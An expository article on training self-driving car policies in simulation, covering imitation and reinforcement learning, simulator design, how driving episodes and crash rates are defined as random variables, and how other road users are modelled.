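# Training autonomous-vehicle policies as optimisation over distributions of driving episodes

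## Driving policies and the simulators that train them

A self-driving car must decide several times a second how hard to accelerate or brake and where to steer. It does this with a driving policy, a function from what the car observes to what it does next, now usually a neural network. Developers can write a policy by hand, but increasingly they train it, and much of the training takes place in simulation. The network drives a very large number of short simulated trips, a program scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the average score. In statistical terms, each trip is a random draw from a distribution of possible trips, and training is a search for the policy with the highest average score over that distribution. What the network can learn depends a good deal on the simulated world in which the trips take place.

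### Between perception and control

In the car, a policy usually runs between perception software and a controller. The perception software turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. The policy uses this description to choose a manoeuvre, which the controller turns into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

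Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run them on a real car. Ten times a second, the network receives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects and the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road, all within 100 metres. It also receives the car's own size and speed, its place in the lane and the next two waypoints on its route. It outputs one of seven accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles, up to 38 degrees either way, which gives 91 possible actions. The network has about 600,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It can be that small because it doesn't have to detect objects in images, which perception has already done.

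An end-to-end policy handles perception inside the network. The policy in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) takes camera images and some context, such as the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs a planned path, which is a list of future positions and headings. A low-level controller computes the control actions that would follow the path and executes only the first before the policy plans again.

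Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a system between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that one part of Waymo's model fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features, and another part generates paths for the vehicle. A separate layer on the car then checks every proposed path, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists physical limits and traffic law among the tests. The vehicle's crash rate depends on both the policy and the checker, so a simulation that runs the policy alone does not measure it.

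### Learning from recorded drivers

One way to train a policy is imitation learning, in its simplest form behaviour cloning, which uses recordings of human driving to teach a network to reproduce what the driver did after each observation. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* calls it the dominant approach. It does not require data from a private fleet. The camera policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data in under a day, on one machine with eight GPUs.

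When a network trains on recorded driving, its predictions have no effect on the next example. Engineers call this open-loop training. On the road, or in a simulator that responds to the network's actions, the loop is closed, so a steering error changes what the cameras pick up a tenth of a second later.

Small errors then compound. If the car drifts a little towards the kerb, the network has few recorded examples of how to get back, because careful drivers rarely drive that close to it. The network's next output is therefore likely to be worse than its last, and the car moves into an even less familiar position. If the policy errs with a small probability ε at each step in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers from its first error, the expected number of steps off course over T steps is about εT²/2, as long as εT is small. If the car recovered from each error at once,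 the number would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and a ten-second drive of 100 steps, that is about 5 bad steps against 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the 5 to about 19. Real policies sometimes recover, so their expected number of bad steps lies between these two estimates.

Rowe and colleagues argue that more recordings of the same kind will not fix this, because good drivers stay out of the states in question. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they trained one network three ways in the same simulator, adapted each version to real images, and scored it on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs real scenes. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6. DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the network drives and an expert policy labels the situations it gets into, scored 30.1 and accounted for most of the improvement. Having copies of the network drive the other vehicles as well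 raised the score to 33.2.

Imitation can also fail because recorded driving is mostly uneventful. A car's present speed therefore predicts its future speed very well, and a network that relies on this shortcut holds its speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. This is called the copycat problem. KE:SAI addresses it by withholding the speed input until the network has learned to interpret the images, which changes the training procedure but does not require a closed loop.

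### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own driving instead of on recordings of human drivers. A reward function scores what happens as the policy drives, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. In the Tartu project, the policy receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint, a collision penalty that grows with the car's speed, and penalties for crossing a red light and for accelerating or cornering at more than 3 m/s². Because the policy generates the situations it trains on, it practises getting out of bad ones. Some developers clone human driving first and add reinforcement learning later.

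The problem is how much driving this training requires. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained each of their networks for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 317 years of driving. Each run took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained for 1.6 billion kilometres, roughly five times the distance that Waymo's cars had covered without a human driver by August 2026.

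A new network drives terribly at first because it acts more or less at random, and it learns the consequences of a collision by having collisions. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that closed-loop training on real roads would be the most realistic but is unsafe. The trial and error therefore happens in simulation.

### From boxes to generated worlds

The fastest simulators represent the world as a list of boxes (vehicles, and sometimes pedestrians and cyclists) on a map of lines, and give the policy part of that list instead of rendered images. *Waymax* (2023) starts each scenario with the road layout and the first second of positions and velocities from a real driving log. The policy and whatever models control the other road users then take over for a fixed number of steps. *GPUDrive* (2024) ran faster than Waymax, which ran out of memory beyond 16 parallel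 worlds in the same tests. PufferDrive is faster still. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report training at 300,000 steps per second on a single GPU. Distelzweig and colleagues put PufferDrive's step rate at roughly 9,000 times that of nuPlan, an established simulator for testing planners.

Giving the policy a list of boxes makes simulation fast, but it also gives the policy too much information. The list contains exact positions and speeds, and in PufferDrive it includes road users whom a parked van would hide from any real sensor, though Waymax can mask hidden objects. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how this extra information affects a network's behaviour. It removed nearby road users one at a time from 16 scenes, 88,000 removals in all, and recorded how much each removal changed the probability of braking. For a policy trained on camera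 views, the effect shrank as the road user became more hidden and reached zero at full occlusion. The policy trained on the full list still reacted to people and cars that no camera on the vehicle could have detected. At blind corners, the camera policy slowed down before anything came into view, while the policy trained on the full list accelerated when the hidden road was empty.

Rendered simulators avoid the problem by giving the policy images. CARLA, the best known, has hand-built towns and a game engine that produces photorealistic camera images, but it is slow. Distelzweig and colleagues cite work that sped CARLA up considerably but still left it slower than nuPlan. That would make even the faster version around four orders of magnitude slower than PufferDrive.

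Two simulators from 2026 are attempts at a compromise. Gigapixel, by Rowe and colleagues, extends PufferDrive with a renderer that draws the abstract world in perspective, using plain blocks for vehicles and people, flat strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU, where an agent step is one step for one road user. With a large image network, the network uses more compute than the rendering. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, and running and updating such a network at every step takes too much compute, so the group trains in stages. They first train a small teacher by reinforcement learning on the abstract list. Then an image-based student drives, while the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from the student's current position. Finally, they retrain only the student's perception on pairs of real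 and simulated images.

The resulting policy scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, against 35.7 for the same architecture cloned from human driving. On the benchmark's hardest tier, it scored 21.6 and the cloned policy scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues attribute the lower score to caution, because their car yields to aggressive traffic and gets stuck, while the cloned car tends to outrun it. The cloned car does hit things at more than twice the speed on average. The blocks cannot represent debris, weather or lighting.

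Pictura takes a similar visual approach. Its developers, at the car-parts supplier Valeo, wrote its renderer to run on the same GPUs as the network. They report up to 500,000 agent steps per second on one H100, but full training runs at the default image size averaged about 40,000 per GPU, or 1.3 million across 32 H100s. That was fast enough to train a policy, Alberti, by reinforcement learning directly from the images, without a teacher.

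Yin and colleagues object to teachers on principle, because a student that copies a teacher with perfect knowledge learns to make decisions that aren't justified by what the student can see. The occlusion experiment supports this objection, and Rowe and colleagues list the same mismatch among their limitations. But Alberti ran red lights about six times as often as its counterparts with the full list, perhaps because a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. Unlike the Gigapixel student, it has also not yet driven from real camera images.

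Reconstructions start with a recording of an actual drive. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the footage, often as a cloud of small coloured blobs known as Gaussian splats, and can then render the scene from positions the original car never occupied. HUGSIM works this way. The images look real, but Gigapixel draws its blocks about a thousand times faster. The images also break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the footage doesn't show what should be there.

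Waymo gives that weakness as a reason for generating the scene instead. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for producing interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors.

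Engineers can steer the simulation in three ways. They can supply driving actions, for instance to replay a recorded encounter with the car going ahead where it originally yielded. They can edit the layout, including roads, signals and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, from a different time of day to an entirely synthetic scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes all the sensors, and a more efficient variant handles longer scenes, which are harder to keep stable.

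The announcement included clips but no benchmark results. Waymo claims a "dramatic reduction in compute" for the efficient variant but gives no figure, and it reports no measure of how closely the generated sensor data or drivers match real ones. The clips show that the model can produce such scenes, but the announcement gives no evidence on whether a policy's behaviour in them predicts its behaviour on a real street.

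### What companies say they use simulation for

Training a policy and testing a fixed one make different demands on a simulator. A developer can fill training with near-collisions at whatever frequency helps, but a test meant to estimate a crash rate has to reflect, or correct for, how often they occur in traffic. A developer can also use a simulator for only one of the two. KE:SAI trained its policy purely by imitation, with no closed-loop stage, and then evaluated it in Nvidia's AlpaSim simulator.

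Waymo says it uses simulation both to train and to test its driving model, and its 2025 account keeps the two uses fairly distinct. The model is trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties. In a second loop, an automated critic flags poor driving on real roads, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and the improved model is tested in the simulator before it goes onto the cars. The 2026 figure of tens of billions of simulated miles is harder to interpret because Waymo gives it as the mileage its critic examines, which doesn't show how much of that driving was used to change the policy.

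It is less clear whether Waymo trains its driver inside the World Model. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the generated worlds as places for Waymo's technology to train on rare cases. Waymo itself writes of preparing the driver for rare situations and of "a more rigorous safety benchmark", which reads more like testing, and does not mention reinforcement learning. In its August 2026 post, a passage crediting closed-loop simulation with making reinforcement learning possible links to the World Model announcement, which hints at training inside generated worlds but does not confirm it.

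## The driving episode as a random variable

To treat a simulated drive as a random draw, a developer must choose what the simulator samples, from which distribution, and when the drive ends. These choices can change a reported crash rate by several orders of magnitude even when the policy stays the same.

### Scenario, episode and trajectory

A scenario is the set of conditions in place before a drive begins: the road, the weather, everyone's starting position and speed, and the settings of the background agents (the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians). An episode is one drive under those conditions, lasting until a stopping condition applies. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the episode produces. A state describes the whole scene at one time step, and an action is the policy's next command to the ego vehicle, the car under training or test. The same scenario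 can produce a different trajectory each time it runs, because some of what happens during the drive is random.

The literature uses the word "scenario" in more than one sense. In a widely used set of definitions, a concrete scenario gives an exact value for every parameter. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, point out that this leaves open whether the values describe only the starting conditions or everything that follows. They distinguish a pre-execution sense, used here, from a post-execution sense, which is closer to a trajectory. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the conditions of a whole episode. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the completed sequence of states and actions. A claim about "a million scenarios"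 can therefore mean a million starting conditions or a million finished runs.

Engineers also write logical scenarios, which give ranges in place of exact values. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which the ego car drives at between 10 and 20 m/s, and a concrete scenario sets the speed at 15 m/s. If the engineer assigns probabilities to the values in these ranges, a program can draw as many concrete scenarios as it needs. A base distribution is a probability distribution over scenarios that is meant to match ordinary traffic as a whole. The term comes from *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018).

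### The probability of a trajectory

Write τ for a trajectory, s₀ for the starting state, aₜ for the action at step t, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Let s₀ include everything the scenario sets, even settings that the policy can't observe. Then

P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

and so on until the episode stops. The simulator draws a start, the policy draws an action, the environment draws the next state, and the last two steps repeat.

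Training changes only the π factors. The other factors are P(s₀), the probability of each starting situation, and the transition probabilities P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which cover the physics of the car and the behaviour of everyone else. Real traffic determines both, but in a simulator someone has to choose them, and those choices limit how good the result can be.

The policy doesn't receive the full state. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) model this with a separate probability for what each vehicle observes, given the true state. In the formula above, π(a | s) then covers both the sensors producing an observation and the network acting on it, and only the network's part is trainable.

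The formula also makes the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is reasonable for the car's own motion, but a human driver may be impatient because of something that happened a minute ago. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider the assumption a poor fit for traffic and show that a standard training method works without it. The product formula also remains exact without the assumption, by the chain rule of probability, if each transition probability is conditioned on the whole history.

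Which factor the designer trains depends on the purpose. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) use the same product in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, but they train the background vehicles to cause more crashes for a car under test whose policy is fixed. In self-play, copies of the ego vehicle's policy drive the other vehicles, so every update to that policy also changes the transition probabilities.

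Once trajectories have probabilities, any number that a program can compute from a trajectory is a random variable. Examples are the total reward, the distance covered, and an indicator that equals 1 if the trajectory contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the expected value of that indicator, which is the sum of P(τ) over all trajectories with a collision. Yang and colleagues define their accident rate this way. Nobody can carry out the sum directly. Yang and colleagues estimate that even an overtaking manoeuvre with three vehicles, simulated for ten seconds at ten steps a second, takes more than a thousand numbers to describe. Developers instead run many episodes and average the indicator over them.

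### Where the randomness enters

In the Tartu project, Sisask and colleagues draw each episode by picking a 200 by 200 metre area of the city and placing 32 agents in it, at least 15 metres apart and ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. Nine in ten agents start out moving along a lane, and the others start parked. The simulator then adds up to 48 stationary vehicles, pedestrians on fixed paths, and a route of up to eight waypoints for each agent. In half of the episodes, all traffic lights are off. In the rest, each light starts in a random state and changes at random times.

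Vehicle physics also varies. Each vehicle gets a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, which limits how hard it can brake or corner, and two multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 that distort its steering and acceleration commands. None of these three numbers is given to the network. Policies trained without the multipliers made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator, where the same command moves the car differently than in training.

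Sensors are another source of randomness. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add noise to the car's estimate of its own state and to its motion, and they hide other agents' goals and accelerations. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The policy itself is also usually random during training, because it samples from its action probabilities. A tester who makes it always take the most probable action is testing a slightly different policy, with its own distribution of trajectories.

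The reward weights in Tartu are also random, and the network receives them as inputs, so some simulated drivers prioritise avoiding collisions above all else and others give it little weight. Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum for evaluation. Their training crash rate is therefore an average over many drivers, many of them reckless by design, and is a poor guide to how often the one driver they would deploy would crash.

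### Length, stopping rules and rates

A crash probability per episode is hard to interpret without the length of the episode. Dividing the probability by the average distance per episode gives a crash rate per kilometre. If episodes average 200 m, one crash per million episodes is one per 200,000 km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, which is one per 4.1 million episodes of 200 m.

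For long drives, the probability of at least one crash stops growing in proportion to distance. If crashes occur at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability over L kilometres is 1 − e^(−λL). At one crash per 200,000 km, a drive of 200,000 km has a 63% chance of containing a crash.

The conversion fails when crashes don't accumulate with distance. In Waymax, the policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had 187 collisions in 44,097 recorded scenarios, each under 100 metres, or one collision per 24 km at best. But 41.7% of those collisions existed at the first time step, typically because the recording placed a pedestrian inside the car's outline. Splitting the same distance into episodes half as long would double these collisions without changing the driving.

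In its own simulated world, the same policy covered more than 3 million km between incidents. Every other vehicle there ran on the same network with settings that put safety first, and the developers had reduced the noise. They judged only five of the Waymax collisions both avoidable and the policy's fault. Even counting only those five, the policy had one collision per 880 km at best, more than three thousand times the incident rate in its own world. Most of the difference comes from the surrounding traffic and from what counts as an incident.

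Stopping rules also affect the count. In *SceneFactory* (2026), a vehicle's drive ends when it reaches its goal, collides, leaves the road or has run for 50 seconds. The simulator then removes the vehicle, so others cannot hit it. Rowe and colleagues leave the offending vehicle in place as an obstacle, so one collision can lead to another. If episodes continue after a collision, the average number of crashes per episode is not the same as the probability of at least one crash. In Tartu, a collision between vehicles ends an agent's drive only if that agent's random collision weight is at least 0.5, which is true of half of the agents.

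*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes a rule that removes a vehicle once its goal lies behind it. This saves training time on drives that can no longer succeed, but any crash the vehicle would have had later isn't counted. Time limits have a similar effect. If a car waits at a junction until it reaches the time limit, the episode counts as crash-free, but the wait doesn't improve the car's crash rate per kilometre because it adds no distance.

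A time limit can also distort training, because a drive on a real road doesn't end after 30 seconds. Sisask and colleagues run episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds and, at the end, add the network's estimate of the reward that would have followed. This removes the incentive for the policy to act as if the drive ends at the cut-off.

### A left turn across one oncoming car

In a small example of these definitions, the ego vehicle needs to turn left across the path of one oncoming car. The gap, the time until the oncoming car would reach the crossing point at its present speed, is uniformly distributed between 2 and 8 seconds. Whatever the gap, the other driver yields with probability 30%, holds speed with probability 69% and accelerates with probability 1%. The policy observes the gap but not the driver's intention. It turns if the gap is at least g seconds and otherwise waits. The episode ends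 after either action. Turning causes a crash if the driver holds speed and the gap is under 3 seconds, or if the driver accelerates and the gap is under 5 seconds.

Gaps range over 6 seconds, so the probability that the policy attempts the turn is (8 − g)/6. Take g between 3 and 5. The policy never accepts a gap under 3 seconds, so a driver who holds speed causes no crash. The only dangerous case is a gap of at least g but under 5 seconds, which has probability (5 − g)/6, together with a driver who accelerates, which has probability 0.01. The two are independent, so

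P(crash) = 0.01(5 − g)/6 for g from 3 to 5.

Below 3 seconds, the drivers who hold speed also add 0.69(3 − g)/6 to the crash probability. At 5 seconds or more, the crash probability is zero.

| Threshold g | Turns attempted | Crash probability per episode | Crash probability per attempted turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 s | 83.3% | 0.333% (1 in 300) | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| 4 s | 66.7% | 0.167% (1 in 600) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |
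| 5 s | 50% | 0 | 0 |

With g = 3, a crash requires a gap between 3 and 5 seconds (probability 2/6), a decision to turn (1) and a driver who accelerates (0.01). These are the factors of the general formula, and their product gives a crash probability of 1/300. Training can change only the decision factor. Raising g to 5 reduces it to 0 for every gap under 5 seconds and leaves the other two unchanged.

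The simulator can draw the other driver's behaviour before the episode, as part of the scenario, or when the ego vehicle turns, as part of a transition. The crash probability is the same either way, because the trajectories have the same probabilities. The percentages model a driver very crudely, and the crash rates are far too high for real traffic, but these numbers keep the arithmetic short.

### Where the distribution comes from

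Recorded traffic is the obvious source for a base distribution. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains about 100,000 recorded scenarios, and Koprulu and colleagues describe uniform sampling from the available scenarios as standard training practice. How often a situation appears in training then depends on where the data vehicles drove and which clips the publisher kept. Wu and colleagues, who consider most logged miles too routine to teach a policy much, take only the maps from the logs and generate the traffic themselves.

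Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total, which the simulator stretches, shears and flips at random. Agents start at random places and drive to goals drawn uniformly over the map. This is a sensible way to produce variety, but destinations in real cities are not uniformly distributed. Real cities also don't switch off all the traffic lights in a given area half the time, as the Tartu simulation does. A crash rate measured under either of these training distributions is therefore not, without adjustment, an estimate of the crash rate on real roads.

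O'Kelly and colleagues tried to estimate a base distribution. They trained a set of neural networks to imitate the drivers in a public dataset of highway traffic, then fitted a probability distribution over the networks' parameters. Each draw sets the surrounding drivers' behaviour and their starting positions and speeds. They state that the accident probability is meaningful only insofar as the base distribution can be estimated. Their model covers highway driving, so it gives no crash probability for a city.

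A developer may instead start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats such a domain as a space of scenarios, but a space doesn't specify how often each scenario occurs. Two companies could agree on the same domain, test the same policy and honestly report different crash probabilities because one assumed denser traffic. In the left-turn example, suppose gaps are uniformly distributed between 2 and 5 seconds instead of 2 and 8. All of these gaps were possible before, but the crash probability doubles for any g from 3 to just under 5.

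No single distribution of driving episodes holds for every car. Someone can try to measure how often events occur for a particular fleet in a particular place and period, but the frequencies can differ greatly with that choice. For human drivers in San Francisco, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 km, about 33 times the national rate of one per 829,000 km. Part of the difference may be in what counts as a crash, since the national figure includes only crashes reported to the police.

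The choice of unit also affects the distribution. Weighting every hour of driving equally gives more congestion than weighting every kilometre equally, because a car in a jam covers little distance per hour. Real driving also has to be divided into episodes. As *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) notes, one real test drive contains one or more concrete scenarios, so someone has to decide where each begins and ends. If every 200-metre episode contains the left turn with g = 3, the car crashes once every 60 km on average, compared with once every 3,000 km if it meets such a turn once in 10 km and nothing else goes wrong.

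### When the policy changes what it meets

The formula accounts for the policy's influence on every state after the first, but P(s₀), the distribution of first states, does not depend on the policy. This is true by construction in a simulator that draws each start afresh. On the road, each episode starts where the previous one ended, so the policy also influences the starting state.

In the left-turn example, waiting ends the episode, but a real car that waits still has to turn, and it meets another oncoming car. If each new car brings an independent gap and driver, and the ego vehicle waits until it accepts a gap, it faces 6/(8 − g) gaps on average. Its crash probability for the whole manoeuvre is then the probability per attempted turn, 0.01(5 − g)/(8 − g). Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 seconds halved the crash probability in the original episodes, partly because they left out the risk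 of the postponed turns. Over the whole manoeuvre, the same change lowers the crash probability from 0.4% to 0.25%, a reduction of 37.5%.

A longer episode solves this problem, but a policy's influence can extend beyond a single episode. A route planner that avoids left turns across traffic changes how often the car faces those turns. Other drivers may also learn how the car behaves. For a fixed policy in a stable environment, one remedy is to let the simulation keep running and measure the distance between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues obtained their figure of 3 million km this way. The policy's driving then determines which of the situations possible in the simulated city come up, and how often.

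The distribution of driving episodes changes during training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as their policy improved, orderly driving in a straight line came to dominate its experience. They discarded up to 80% of the samples because the policy could learn little more from them. Do and colleagues describe a less stable case, in which one model generates difficult scenarios while the policy retrains on them. Each changes in response to the other, so the policy may face a different distribution from the one it trained on earlier.

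## Modelling other road users as random variables

Much of what can go wrong in a driving episode depends on other people. In the trajectory formula, their behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, so a simulator can't draw an episode without a rule for what every other road user does next. Treating them as random variables means writing that rule as a conditional distribution,

P(bₜ | hₜ),

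where bₜ stands for the actions of all the background agents at step t, and hₜ for everything that has happened in the episode so far, including the ego vehicle's own moves.

The distribution P describes what an outside observer could predict about other road users. It doesn't assume that people drive at random. A driver may know exactly where she is going, but the car behind her can't observe her plans. If P matches how people behave, and the starting situations are also right, averages over simulated episodes match averages over real drives. Nobody has the true P, so developers substitute recordings, hand-written rules, models learned from recordings, or copies of the policy they are training.

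### Replaying recorded tracks

In log replay, the simulator draws a recorded scene and moves every background agent along its recorded track, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. Only the choice of scene is random.

Replayed traffic is as realistic as simulated traffic gets, as long as the ego vehicle does what the recorded car did. But if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver, the car behind doesn't react and runs into it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both all collisions and at-fault collisions for tests in replayed traffic. A collision counts as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front and the ego vehicle was moving towards it. One of the paper's policies collided in 2.0% of scenarios and was at fault in 0.7%, so by this rule it was not at fault in about two thirds of its collisions.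 The rule is crude, because it also clears an ego vehicle that cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind.

Pedestrians on replayed tracks cause the same problem. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 collisions that their policy, Gigaflow, had in 1,118 scenarios of the nuPlan benchmark, where pedestrians follow their recorded paths. In four, a pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or already swerving. Nine more came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, and two from other vehicles running red lights.

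A recording also contains road users who appear only partway through. If the ego vehicle has left its recorded path by then, one of them may appear on top of it. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a check that prevents such collisions. The simulator adds a new road user only if the ego vehicle is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of its recorded pose and the new road user would not hit any visible road user. However, this also means that a policy that strays from the recording encounters less traffic.

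When a policy trains against replayed traffic, other road users never respond to its actions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained some policies this way, with only the ego vehicle learning. These policies were at fault in 0.2–0.3% of scenarios in replayed traffic, a lower rate than any of their self-play policies. When copies of the same policies drove all the vehicles, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%.

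### A formula for following the car ahead

A rule-based agent reacts, at least to some things. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which the traffic physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a driver's acceleration from his speed v, the gap s to the vehicle in front, and the speed Δv at which he is closing that gap:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

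Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a his maximum acceleration, b the braking he finds comfortable, s₀ the gap he leaves at a standstill and T the time gap he keeps when moving. The exponent δ is usually 4, and s\* is the gap he wants. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and he accelerates until he reaches v₀. As the actual gap shrinks towards s\* and below it, the last term dominates and he brakes.

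Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 m/s and would like to do 15, with a = 1.5 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s. Behind a car at the same speed, he wants a gap of 2 + 15 = 17 metres and settles at about 19. If the ego vehicle cuts in at his speed and halves that gap to 9.5 metres, he brakes at 3.6 m/s², which is firm but plausible. If it leaves him 5 metres, the formula gives braking of 16 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Unless the simulator caps braking, a policy that trains among such drivers can learn that cutting in is safe because the car behind always stops in time.

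The formula is deterministic. A simulator can add randomness by drawing v₀ and T separately for each driver, so that some tailgate and others hang back. Every driver still pays perfect attention and reacts instantly.

The formula also covers only acceleration, so steering has to be specified separately. In nuPlan, IDM vehicles follow the centre of a lane, and in the Waymax simulator they follow the recorded driver's path. They react to whatever is ahead of them on that path, but they don't leave it to avoid a car, and they may turn across one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blame 55.6% of Gigaflow's 187 collisions in Waymax on unavoidable behaviour by IDM vehicles, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle.

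### Models learned from recordings

A generative traffic model estimates P from data. Many of the current ones resemble language models. SMART, a widely used example, cuts recorded motion into short pieces, assigns each piece to an entry in a fixed vocabulary of movements (a token), and learns to predict the next token for every road user from the map and everyone's past tokens. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, write the distribution as

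P(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, c) = P(aₜ¹ | a₍<ₜ₎, c) × … × P(aₜᴺ | a₍<ₜ₎, c),

where aₜⁱ is the token of road user i at step t, a₍<ₜ₎ is the list of all earlier tokens, and c is the scene. Every token is a random draw, so the same start can lead to many futures. The agents react, because the ego vehicle's past moves are among the inputs. The product means that they choose independently within a step. Two drivers can pick the same gap at the same moment, and neither can respond until the next step.

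Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge, which started in 2023, is the standard test of how realistic such models are. A model receives 1.1 seconds of a real scene and generates several possible versions of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. The benchmark calculates how probable the recorded future is under the generated ones, using measures of speed and acceleration, interaction between road users, and position on the map. It combines these results into a score between 0 and 1.

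Under the 2023 rules, the recorded human driving scored 0.722, and the best model that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list scored 0.659. A model in which nobody moves scored 0.501, probably because so many recorded vehicles are parked or waiting. Gigaflow, which was trained without human driving data, scored 0.619. The benchmark also counts 30% of recorded pedestrians as in a collision, presumably because the boxes around people walking together overlap. A model has to reproduce those overlaps to get a full score.

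Later papers use later versions of the scoring. Chang and colleagues report 0.720 for SMART and 0.766 for CAT-K, which is SMART with further closed-loop training. In the 2026 human-data paper, a public CAT-K-style checkpoint scored 0.755 for realism, the highest in that comparison.

A model can score highly even if its drivers respond incorrectly to an unusual ego vehicle. Each recorded scene has one future, in which the other road users reacted to what the recorded car did. The data contain few examples of how people react to a car that does something no human driver would, but a policy early in training does such things constantly.

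The other weakness is that the generated drivers crash too often. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that in the two best entries of the 2024 challenge, agents collided in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. Suppose each scenario contains 100 cars that each drive 100 metres, which is a generous assumption. At the national rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, human drivers would crash in about one in 83,000 scenarios, compared with one in 20 for the models. Many minor collisions go unreported, but too few to explain a gap this large. A tester who puts a driving policy into this traffic will therefore learn little about the policy from most of the crashes.

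SMART and CAT-K are also slow. On one A100 GPU, Chang and colleagues simulated 22.5 scenarios per second with either model, compared with 212 with a small self-play network.

### Copies of the policy

In self-play, every copy of the policy observes its own surroundings at each step and samples an action from the distribution the network outputs, so each agent's behaviour is random and depends on what the others do. No one has to write driving rules or collect recordings of human drivers.

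Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues proposed such copies as a more reliable replacement for the generative models. They took 10,000 starting scenes from Waymo's data, rewarded each agent for reaching the point where the recorded road user ended up, and penalised it for colliding or leaving the road. They trained a network of about 50,000 parameters in a day on one GPU. In 10,000 unseen scenes, the agents reached 99.8% of their goals, with collisions at 0.44% and road departures at 0.31%. By "reliable" they mean that the agents do what the designer specified, which here did not include driving like a person.

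Gigaflow, from a group at Apple, is the largest published example. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on a single eight-GPU machine, with up to 150 agents in each, and simulates 42 years of driving per hour. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in just under ten days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a cost of under $5 per million km, which puts the whole run at less than $8,000. The Tartu project of Sisask and colleagues replicates the approach on a smaller scale.

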